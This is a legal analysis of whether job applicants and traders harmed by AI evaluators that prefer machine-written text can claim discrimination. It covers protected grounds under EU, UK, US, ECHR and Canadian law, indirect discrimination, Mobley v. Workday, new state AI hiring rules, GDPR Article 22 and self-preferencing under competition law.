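Claimants rarely have direct proof of an employer's reasons, so the law helps them establish those reasons. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a rejected applicant can start by showing that she was qualified for an available job and was turned down in circumstances that suggest unlawful discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and she can try to show that it is a pretext. Under both EU directives, once she has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

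These rules do little for the bookkeeper. Her best evidence would be a test showing that the evaluator prefers machine prose. But an employer accused of racism or sexism could use the same test in its defence, since a preference for a writing style is a lawful reason for choosing someone. Stronger evidence of AI–AI bias would therefore also strengthen the employer's case that it did not reject her on a protected ground.

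Under Title VII, a claimant needs to show only that a listed trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. If an AI evaluator marked the bookkeeper down partly for her prose and partly for being a woman, she would therefore have a claim against the employer based on her sex, not her prose.

### How a closed list works

The EU Court of Justice has explained how EU law treats someone whose trait is not on the list of protected grounds. Karsten Kaltoft had looked after children in his home for the Danish municipality of Billund for about fifteen years. He was obese, and the municipality had paid for fitness training to help him lose weight. In 2010 it dismissed him, citing a fall in the number of children. He was the only childminder to lose his job, and both sides agreed that his obesity had come up at a meeting about the dismissal. His union sued, and the Danish court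 asked the Court of Justice whether EU law forbids discrimination on grounds of obesity.

In *Case C-354/13* (2014), the Court held that EU law does not prohibit discrimination on grounds of obesity as such. Neither the EU treaties nor Directive 2000/78 mentions obesity, and the Court held that the directive's list of protected grounds is exhaustive and that judges should not extend it by analogy. Whether it was fair to dismiss a good childminder for his weight made no difference. A court that followed this reasoning would find that unaided writers are not on the list, and would not need to ask whether they resemble a religious minority.

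Kaltoft could still argue that his obesity was a disability. The Court said that obesity could count as one if it involved a long-term limitation that hindered someone's working life, whether or not the person had contributed to the condition. The law can therefore protect someone with an unlisted trait if that trait coincides with a listed one.

Some unassisted people could use a similar route. A person who cannot operate a chatbot because of a brain injury may be disabled in law. The *Equality Act 2010* forbids employers to treat a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, unless they can justify it. An applicant could argue that her unaided style arose from her disability, and she would not need a comparator. The rule does not apply if the employer did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to.

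People who refuse to use AI on principle might claim discrimination on the ground of religion or belief. The *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020) notes that in Britain this ground includes philosophical belief. British tribunals have accepted ethical veganism, but they require a belief to be serious, coherent and about an important aspect of human life, so disliking chatbots would not be enough. Someone who thinks it wrong to present a machine's words as her own might meet the standard. To win a direct claim, she would also have to show that she was rejected because of that belief, and plain prose alone would not reveal it to the evaluator. Her claim would be stronger if she explained her refusal in the letter and the evaluator marked her down for the explanation.

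American law protects religion but not secular philosophy. Title VII also requires employers to accommodate an applicant's religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. An applicant from a religious community that shuns AI could perhaps ask for a person to read her cover letter.

A legislature can add grounds to a closed list. The directives set minimum standards, and when Kaltoft lost his job Danish law already forbade discrimination by political affiliation and social origin, which neither directive lists. Denmark could in principle add "writing without AI". It would have to decide whether the new ground should also protect people who write with AI, as the ground of sex protects both men and women. If it did, an employer that asked for letters written without AI could be discriminating against people who use it. The *Equality Act 2010* shows how to avoid this. Under the Act,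 an employer does not discriminate against people who are not disabled merely by treating disabled people more favourably.

### Belonging to the majority

Under US law, humans' position as the dominant group would not prevent them from suing. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer, the Ohio Department of Youth Services, had denied her a promotion and then demoted her, giving the job to a gay colleague each time. Title VII's ban on sex discrimination has covered sexual orientation since 2020. But the appeals court for her region required members of a majority group also to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority.

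All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected that rule, which fits neither the text of the law nor earlier decisions, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. In her opinion, quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson relied on the word "individual". She reasoned that Congress gave every individual the same protection, whatever the size of the group they belong to, and left courts no room to demand more of some claimants. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated against Ames, but sent her case back to the lower courts to consider under the ordinary standard.

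*Ames* shows that if Congress added "being human" to the list, a human claimant would not have to prove that humans were oppressed. In this respect the law is broader than the philosophical view that people can discriminate only against disadvantaged groups. But the decision adds no grounds to the list. Ames could sue because sexual orientation was already covered. A group defined by an unlisted trait is not covered, whether it is a majority or a minority.

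### Why an AI agent makes a poor comparator

Philosophers disagree about whether discrimination requires a comparator, but European legislators have written one into the definition. In both directives, direct discrimination occurs when "one person" is treated less favourably "than another", which most naturally means "than another person". The *Equality Act 2010* refers to how the discriminator treats or would treat "others".

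The Act's explanatory notes describe the comparator as a person who does not share the claimant's protected characteristic but whose circumstances are not materially different. This person can be hypothetical, so the claimant does not have to find a real one. In the notes' example, an employer does not shortlist a blind woman for a job involving computers because it wrongly assumes that blind people cannot use them. The right comparator is someone who is not blind and has the same ability to do the job.

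To apply this to the textile trader, a court would have to imagine a person who has the same towels and prices but is not human. An AI agent is not a person in law, though the company that owns it is. The hotel could answer that it treated the two businesses differently because of how they sell, not because one owner is human and the other is a company. If the winning agent could answer queries at night or update its offer automatically, the hotel might add that the two businesses' circumstances were materially different.

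The American statute is less of an obstacle because Title VII forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" a listed trait and does not mention anyone who was treated better. American courts often look at how an employer treated similar workers, but mainly as evidence of the employer's reason. If Congress ever protected humans as such and extended the law to suppliers, a note of "rejected: human seller" in the purchasing agent's records might be enough without a comparator.

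If a country gave AI agents legal personality, that would remove most of the difficulty in Europe too. The trader could then compare himself with the agent as one legal person with another, though he would still need a protected ground.

### The European Convention's "other status"

Some constitutions and treaties have open lists of protected grounds, which allow judges to recognise new ones. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race and several others, and ends its list with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights treats the list as illustrative but still requires an "identifiable characteristic, or status", as it explained in *Biao v Denmark* (2014).

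In *Carson and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the Court read that phrase broadly but still rejected the claim. British pensioners who had moved abroad complained that their pensions did not rise with inflation, while those of pensioners in Britain did. The Court accepted that place of residence is an aspect of personal status, although people can choose where to live. However, the majority thought that the pensioners were not in a relevantly similar position to people living in Britain. The dissenting judges replied that residence was the only difference between them. The claim therefore failed for lack of a comparator, which the bookkeeper has, but the bookkeeper's case has no protected ground.

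A lawyer for the bookkeeper could build on *Carson*. legalblog.ie's *Other Equality Grounds* notes in its summary of the case that a status does not have to be innate. The Council of Europe's description of its guide to Article 14 lists immigration and employment status among those that have qualified. If residence can be a status, perhaps never using a model to write can be one too. It may affect her prospects with many employers, and it is at least as easy to describe as residence.

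The other side would say that "unassisted" describes a letter, not its writer. Choice also affects how strictly the Court examines a distinction. In *Bah v United Kingdom*, a housing case, the Court accepted immigration status as a status but gave the government more latitude because immigration status, unlike race or sex, involved an element of choice. Writing without a model involves much more choice than immigration status does. Even if the bookkeeper had a status, a government could probably defend the distinction with a fairly ordinary reason, such as the cost of having people read every letter.

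Article 14 also has a narrow reach. The Convention binds states, so the bookkeeper would have a better chance if she had applied to a government tax office rather than a private firm. Article 14 is also only "accessory" to other rights, as Giegerich explains in *Essentials of European Law*, so she would have to connect her rejection with a right such as respect for private life, and one failed application would rarely be enough. A trader whose towels a public hospital rejected would struggle too, because the Convention's right to property protects what people already own, not orders they hope to win. LawEuro's *Scope of the ECHR* notes that a later agreement, Protocol No. 12, makes non-discrimination a free-standing right. Many European states, including the United Kingdom, have not ratified it.

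### The EU Charter

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. The list is longer than the directives' and includes social origin, language and property. An applicant who could not afford a good model might argue that the evaluator had treated her worse because she lacked property. A migrant whose letter showed that English was not her first language might argue that the evaluator had marked her down for her language. Writing unaided is not on the list, but it could still be covered because the words "such as" allow for other grounds.

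The property argument is difficult to make because the evaluator does not respond to wealth. A rich applicant who writes her own letter still gets a low score, and a poor one with a free chatbot may do well. "Language" normally means a language such as French or Polish, and a court might hesitate to extend it to a preference for smooth sentences. A judge who wanted to recognise unaided writing as a new ground would also have to explain why it belongs with existing grounds such as birth, disability and political opinion.

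The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Kaltoft could not rely on it because the Court held that dismissal for obesity as such fell outside the scope of EU law. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court allowed a job applicant to rely on Article 21 against a religious employer, but Directive 2000/78 already covers religion. Against a private employer, then, Article 21's open list of grounds adds little to the directive's closed list. The best test case would be one against an EU institution that screened job applicants with a biased evaluator.

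### Canada's analogous grounds

Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms names several grounds of discrimination, and courts can add others that are "analogous" to them. The leading case is *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999). Members of the Batchewana Band, a First Nation in Ontario, could not vote in the band's elections if they lived off its reserve. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was discrimination and recognised "Aboriginality-residence" as an analogous ground. Many members had left because the reserve lacked jobs or housing. Others had left because women who married outside the community had lost their legal status as members. They could not simply choose to move back, and they still belonged to the band while living elsewhere.

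Two of the judges, Beverley McLachlin and Michel Bastarache, gave the test that later courts have used. An analogous ground is a personal characteristic that people cannot change, or can change only "at unacceptable cost to personal identity". Religion is the usual example of the second kind. The two judges added that the government has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change these characteristics.

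That last point supports the unassisted applicant's case. A government may have good reason to expect bookkeepers to understand tax law, but it is hard to see why it should expect them to have software write their letters. Having to use a model may also harm an applicant's identity if she has always seen her writing as part of who she is, or if her religion forbids AI.

Most people can ask a model for a letter without changing their identity, and many would be glad to. In *Corbiere*, the court recognised the residence of band members as an analogous ground, but not residence in general, since an ordinary Canadian's decision about where to live does not usually bear on identity in the same way. By this reasoning, a court might protect people who refuse AI for reasons of conscience but not those who simply have not used it. Canadian courts also have reason to be cautious, because once they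 recognise an analogous ground, it remains one in every later case.

The identity argument hardly applies in the tool case, since few people would feel they had lost part of themselves by changing from one chatbot to another. Being human easily passes the *Corbiere* test, because nobody can stop being human, but the trader would still need a comparator. Section 15 binds legislatures and governments. Separate human rights statutes cover private employers in Canada, and most of these have closed lists of protected grounds.

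### Should the law protect groups that algorithms create?

Open lists therefore do little to help the bookkeeper, since the private firms most likely to reject her are mostly subject to closed lists. Several legal scholars have asked whether the law should change now that algorithms can sort people by traits that no legislator thought of listing. Nardocci observes that AI systems produce new and unstable groups, which are hard to match to the traits that the law recognises. A system may treat people differently because of the objects they own or the places they pass through. If those traits have no connection with a listed ground, current EU law does not forbid the difference in treatment.

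In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter argues that groups created by algorithms deserve protection even though they do not resemble traditionally protected groups. Algorithms may sort people into dog owners or video gamers, or into groups that have no name because only the machine can detect what their members share. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and they could give up their dogs. But people cannot change a trait to improve their chances if they do not know that it counts, or if it will count differently next week. Wachter calls such traits *artificially immutable* because the groups are opaque, vague and unstable, people join them unknowingly and involuntarily, and no social concept exists for them.

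Her theory fits the bookkeeper's case only while the bookkeeper doesn't know about the bias, and so can no more adapt to it than to a preference about birthplace. Once newspapers have reported the bias, the bookkeeper can adapt in a minute. Much of the artificial immutability then disappears, at least for people who have access to a model and don't object to using one.

The tool case is a better fit, because publicity does not help applicants much. Pagan and colleagues found that evaluators agreed fairly well about which model had written the best letter when they saw only the letters (average rank correlation 0.63), but much less when they also saw the CV (0.27). Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most sensitive to the choice of writing model when it saw only the letters, and the least sensitive when it also saw the CV. An applicant who knew this would still need to know which evaluator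 the employer uses and what the employer shows it, and the employer might replace the evaluator before she found out.

In *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law in the Context of Algorithmic Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius consider how to design the list of protected grounds. Their examples include algorithms that treat people differently according to their web browser or apartment number. Neither is a protected ground or necessarily correlates with one, but the result can still be unfair, for instance if it deepens social inequality. A closed list gives employers and applicants certainty but cannot deal with such cases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius favour a more open system, in which courts could consider new grounds and decision-makers could defend a distinction with a good justification.

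In such a system, a private employer would have to explain its evaluator's preference. It could probably justify higher marks for letters that address the duties in the advertisement. Extra marks for polish would be harder to justify in a job that involves no writing, especially if an easy correction was available. The argument in the applicant case would then move from whether unaided writers are the right kind of group to whether the employer had a good reason, which is what the bookkeeper wants to dispute.

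Tarunabh Khaitan's *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) offers a stricter test, under which a ground merits protection if it meets two conditions. First, it must divide people into groups, at least one of which is at a substantial, pervasive and lasting disadvantage compared with another. Second, it must be either a trait that people cannot effectively change or a valuable choice that they should be free to make. Race and religion meet both conditions.

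Unaided writing does not meet Khaitan's first condition today, because the disadvantage is recent and nobody has shown that it extends beyond a few kinds of decision. It might meet the second if writing in one's own words is a valuable choice, as many people think it is. Using one chatbot instead of another meets neither. Being human meets the second condition because people cannot change it, but it does not meet the first, since humans are not at a lasting disadvantage compared with any other group of persons. If AI agents came to dominate trade and the law treated them as persons, being human might meet the first condition too.

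The main objection to a fully open list of protected grounds is that it would make the concept of discrimination meaningless. An employer with one post and 200 applicants has to reject 199 people, each of whom differs from the successful applicant in some way. If any difference could be a protected ground, all 199 could sue, whether they were rejected for lack of experience or for the font on their CV. Discrimination law would become a general duty to make good decisions, and judges would review every employer's choices. It might also become harder to express what is especially bad about racism if the same law covered trivial differences such as the choice of font.

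Supporters of open lists of protected grounds can reply that the European Court of Human Rights has used one for decades without having to uphold trivial complaints. The chapter *Discrimination Grounds* explains that courts examine distinctions based on traits such as sexual orientation strictly, and distinctions based on other grounds much less strictly, so a complaint about a typeface would fail quickly.

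But Article 14 binds states, which can afford lawyers and are used to giving reasons for what they do. Under an open list, a firm with twenty employees would have to prepare a defence even against weak claims, and it could not be sure in advance which of its practices a court might find to rest on a protected ground. Khaitan's conditions would remove most of that uncertainty, but they would also exclude the bookkeeper. A legislature could help her without opening the list by adding one narrow ground, such as refusing on principle to use AI, but this would not help people who write without a model because they cannot afford one or have never learned how to use one.

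## Indirect discrimination, liability and other legal remedies

Suppose the unassisted bookkeeper is 58. Many statutes protect older workers, though none protects people for writing their own letters. If older applicants use AI less than younger ones, an evaluator that favours AI-written prose will reject them more often. She could then claim indirect discrimination, or "disparate impact" in US law, without showing that anyone meant to disadvantage older people. Under existing law, AI–AI bias is most likely to reach a court through a claim of this kind.

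### The steps of a claim

The US Supreme Court established this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department until Title VII took effect in 1965. Afterwards, workers needed a high-school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests to move to a better department. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the better jobs well. The Court held that Title VII forbids a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable connection with the job, even if the employer has no discriminatory purpose.

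Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, and the EU directives contain a similar one.

| Step | Title VII | EU directives | What the bookkeeper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | A particular employment practice | An apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice | Evidence that an evaluator scored her letter |
| Disparity | A disparate impact on a protected group | A "particular disadvantage" for a protected group | Evidence that her group uses AI less and loses by it |
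| Justification | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it | An argument that style has little to do with bookkeeping |
| Alternative | She can still win if the employer refuses a less harmful alternative | A practice is not "necessary" if a less harmful one would do | A cheap way to correct the evaluator |

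American law covers age in a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over but gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does. An employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to adopt a less harmful alternative. A 58-year-old would therefore have a stronger claim in Germany than in Ohio.

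The textile trader has no comparable claim. The US Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids only intentional racial discrimination in business contracts, and Title VII does not cover suppliers. In the tool case, an applicant might argue that people of her ethnic group more often use the models that evaluators mark down. She would need data on which ethnic groups use which models. Poverty itself is not a protected ground in the main statutes.

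### Who uses AI less

In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 25% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of those 65 and over. These figures count anyone who had ever tried it, for any purpose, so they are a poor guide to how many people use a model to write job applications in late 2026. Most job seekers already report using AI for that, so the age gap may be smaller among applicants than in the general population.

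The gap between men and women has narrowed much more. OpenAI analysed the first names of ChatGPT's users and found that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. A woman claiming sex discrimination would therefore need evidence that women in her occupation still use AI less when applying for jobs.

The effect probably helps some disabled people and harms others. A person with dyslexia may gain a great deal from a writing model, while someone whose impairment makes a chatbot hard to use may lose. American disability law is well suited to such differences because it also forbids unjustified selection criteria that screen out *an individual* with a disability, so the claimant does not need statistics about disabled people in general. A claimant alleging religious discrimination probably would need statistics, and might have to collect them herself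 from a community that avoids AI.

Some protected groups may gain from the preference for machine prose. After ChatGPT's release, the measured quality of university admissions essays rose most among international applicants. If migrants use models to write in a second language, an evaluator that favours machine prose may help them compete with native speakers who write unaided. An employer that corrected the evaluator to help older applicants might then take away that advantage from migrants.

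### A large bias can produce a small disparity

Take the shortlisting rates from the ten-application example, 32% for assisted applicants and 20% for equally qualified unassisted ones. Suppose also that 60% of younger applicants use a model and 35% of older ones do. (These two shares are invented.) Each age group's shortlisting rate is then an average of the two rates:

Younger: 0.60 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.272

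Older: 0.35 × 0.32 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.242

Ratio: 0.242 ÷ 0.272 = 0.89

American lawyers often begin with the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The guideline formally covers race, sex and ethnic group, but the same arithmetic can serve as a rough check for age. This evaluator passes that check with a ratio of 89%.

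Yet unassisted applicants do only 62.5% as well as assisted ones (0.20 ÷ 0.32), far below four-fifths. The disparity between age groups is smaller because each group contains both assisted and unassisted applicants. With 60% of younger applicants assisted, the evaluator would fail the four-fifths test only if fewer than about 15% of older applicants were assisted. Even Pew's figures for adults under 30 and those aged 50 to 64 would give a ratio of 0.85, which passes.

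Passing the four-fifths rule does not end a case, because American courts also ask whether a difference could be due to chance. That depends on the number of applicants. For a gap of three percentage points to reach the usual 5% level of significance, each age group would need roughly

2 × 0.257 × 0.743 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 1,630 applicants

where 0.257 is the average shortlisting rate. A small accountancy firm will never have that many, but the company that supplies its software may have them within a day. EU law has no fixed threshold either. Nardocci notes that the meaning of "particular disadvantage" remains unclear, which leaves room to argue about a ratio of 0.89.

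An ordinary bias audit could miss the problem. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. The one model from 2023 favoured names associated with white people by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured names associated with Black people by up to 3.01 points. Both candidates in each pair had the same qualifications in the same words, so the test could not detect a preference for one style of prose. An employer could therefore publish such a result in good faith while its evaluator rejected older applicants for how they write.

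Nardocci thinks that indirect discrimination fits AI poorly, partly because systems rely on chains of correlated features that nobody can trace. Here the chain is fairly short. Age affects whether people use AI, using AI affects their style, and style affects the score. An investigator can test the last two links with matched letters, but the first is harder to establish.

### Whether the employer can justify it

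Once the bookkeeper has shown a disparity, the employer has to defend the practice. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, describe this step as a question about what causes the disparity. A gap between groups may be lawful if it comes from job-related qualifications such as education and experience, but not if it comes from stand-ins for the group, such as a name or address. They built 60,800 artificial résumés to measure these two effects separately, and found patterns that a comparison of average scores misses.

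Writing style does not fit clearly into either category. The employer could more easily defend giving marks for relevance than for polish, as under an open list of grounds. It would also matter, as in *Griggs*, if people who lacked the favoured feature were already doing the work well.

The last step favours the bookkeeper under Title VII and EU law, because Xu and colleagues' panel vote is a cheap alternative. An employer that knew about it and refused to use it would need a good reason, such as evidence that the panel chose worse candidates. In a US age claim, this step does not apply, and the employer could try to argue that choosing a standard commercial tool was reasonable.

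### The American retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to give them low priority. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, stopped using the theory in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency argued such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

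The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 it voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. It later sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are apparently the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

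Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, and only Congress can remove it, so the bookkeeper can still sue. But she would probably have to find her own lawyer and experts, and there may be less public data to help her.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case on automated hiring is a private lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system since 2017 and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

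Mobley's case tests most of what the bookkeeper would have to prove, although it does not concern machine-written text. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action. The standard at that stage is low, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains. Mobley only had to allege a single policy, which was the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

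Workday then argued that the age statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, but two federal appeals courts in other regions have accepted similar ones. By April the two sides were disputing whether the question should go to a higher court immediately, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026). If Workday's view prevailed, the 58-year-old bookkeeper would lose her best federal claim, regardless of the figures on AI use.

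In June 2026 Lin allowed a claim closer to the bookkeeper's. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleged that the software had screened her out through patterns linked to medical leave and treatment, as HR Dive reported. Lin had dismissed an earlier version that did not make this connection. The ruling suggests that a claim can proceed if the claimant explains how an apparently neutral feature of an application stands in for a protected trait, though she would still have to prove it at trial.

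On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not record it. The applicants also describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

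These are one side's arguments, but they show how hard it would be to prove a claim about AI–AI bias. Like Mobley, the bookkeeper would need to know who was scored and how old they were, and would also need to know who had used a model. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with the job posting. Pagan and colleagues found that language models rate letters more highly when they are closer to the advertisement, so it would be worth testing whether Workday's feature also favours applications that models have tailored.

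### Employer, vendor or model

An employer is liable for indirect discrimination even if it did not know about the bias and bought the evaluator from someone else. The harder question in Mobley's case was whether the vendor is also liable. Workday, the vendor, argued that it only sells software and makes no hiring decisions.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin relied on the statutory definition of "employer", which includes "any agent of" an employer. A company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated such a function, because the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' own criteria.

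She tested Workday's position with the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers could succeed only if they knew. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

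Lin also saw no legal difference between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a person. In an earlier case, a company that administered an employer's pensions was liable because its tables gave men higher payments than women. It would be odd if the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

The ruling covers only the early stage of one case, and Workday still says that employers make the decisions. The age statute exempts employers with fewer than twenty workers, and Title VII also exempts small employers, so a vendor that screens applicants for an exempt firm is probably not liable as its agent. If the developer of the underlying language model sells a general-purpose model to a vendor and knows nothing about the employers, no employer has delegated hiring to the developer.

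The model itself cannot be liable, because these statutes impose duties on legal persons, such as companies, and a model is not one. The court treated Workday as the agent and its algorithms as the means by which it acted. Whether a model can discriminate in a moral sense does not affect this. A model has no money to pay damages, and a court that wants an evaluator changed has to order a company to change it. Bano and Zowghi (2026) add that people decide what data and safeguards a system has and how a company responds to complaints. Giving AI agents legal personality could leave claimants worse off if it let companies shift their liability to an agent with no assets.

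### New rules on automated hiring

No federal statute covers AI in hiring, so states and cities have written their own rules. The entries for Illinois, New York City and Connecticut draw on Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

| Place | In force | Main rule | Limit in the bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Employers must have an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool | Audits compare sexes and ethnic groups, not ages |
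| California | October 2025 | State discrimination law expressly covers automated hiring tools, and employers must keep records for four years | She still needs a protected ground |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect | She still needs a protected ground |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | She must first prove discrimination |
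| Colorado | January 2027 | Employers must give notice, an explanation and a chance of human review | She cannot sue for breach of these duties |

These rules are useful only if they are enforced. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had enforced its law ineffectively, misdirecting complaints and checking published audits only superficially. Connecticut's rule mostly confirms what American courts had already held, that employers cannot avoid liability by delegating decisions. The state's anti-discrimination commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection from liability.

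Colorado has replaced its 2024 law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that the new law drops this duty and the yearly impact assessments. Developers and deployers may still be liable under the state's ordinary discrimination law, each according to its share of the fault, and a contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination.

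The remaining remedies could help the bookkeeper without reference to a protected ground. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an employer to describe the decision and the technology's role in it within thirty days of a rejection. If she asks, the employer must generally also tell her the tool's name and version. In the tool case, this would reduce the guesswork about which evaluator an employer uses, but only after the applicant had been rejected.

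She may also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the original evidence and not simply defer to the system's output. This is a good remedy for AI–AI bias, because human readers by definition do not share it. But the employer has to offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and reviewing 200 rejected applicants may not be. She has no right to have the score itself corrected.

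The Colorado act does not apply to a tool that only summarises applications for a person to read, without scoring or ranking them, although a summary could also favour machine-written letters. Nor does it cover buying towels. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, as EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay its start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

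The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as "high-risk". Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must monitor the systems they use and tell candidates about them. A rejected candidate can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

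The act's rules on bias in data cover bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or that leads to discrimination EU law already prohibits. A provider could therefore test its evaluator carefully for differences by sex and ethnic origin but never for a preference for machine prose. The bookkeeper has a better chance under the general accuracy requirement, if she can persuade a regulator that an evaluator misled by style is inaccurate.

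### Rights over automated decisions

People can challenge automated decisions under EU data protection law without showing a disparity between groups. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. An employer can rely on exceptions, such as explicit consent, but must then normally let the applicant put her case to a person and contest the decision.

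Employers might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve each result. The EU Court of Justice limited this tactic in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a German credit-scoring agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that ranks the bookkeeper 150th of 200 may have made the decision, even if a recruiter later clicks "reject". In another credit case in 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result.

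A truthful explanation might not reveal the bias. The employer could say that the evaluator considered the letter's relevance, clarity and tone, and not know that it scores machine prose higher on all three. The GDPR also gives the applicant no right to the job or to a reviewer with better judgement. If a recruiter reads her letter carefully and agrees with the ranking, Article 22 no longer applies. Article 22 protects only living individuals, so a textile company cannot rely on it, though a sole trader might.

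Some American applicants are trying a similar approach through consumer law. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, compiles profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, as Mills reports. The claim treats these profiles rather like credit reports. That could help an applicant find errors in her data, but a low score for her writing would not count as such an error.

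### When a vendor's evaluator favours its own writer

Competition law could apply if a company sold both an evaluator to employers and a writing assistant to applicants, and the evaluator favoured the assistant's letters. Applicants would then have a reason to buy that company's assistant even if a rival's wrote better letters, and the company would profit from the gate tax its evaluator had created.

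The nearest precedent is *Google Shopping*. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping-comparison service above its rivals' in search results, and the EU Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Under the judgment, favouring one's own products is unlawful only if the firm is dominant in a market and its conduct departs from normal competition and is capable of harming competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by forbidding the largest platforms to favour their own products in rankings, but it covers only the companies and services that the Commission has designated.

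A company that never told its evaluator to favour anything could still be liable in the EU, where a dominant firm can abuse its position without intending to. Its defence would be weaker if tests had revealed the preference and it had done nothing. American law is generally more tolerant of firms that favour their own products, but a claimant would have a better chance if the company had made employers or applicants take both products together.

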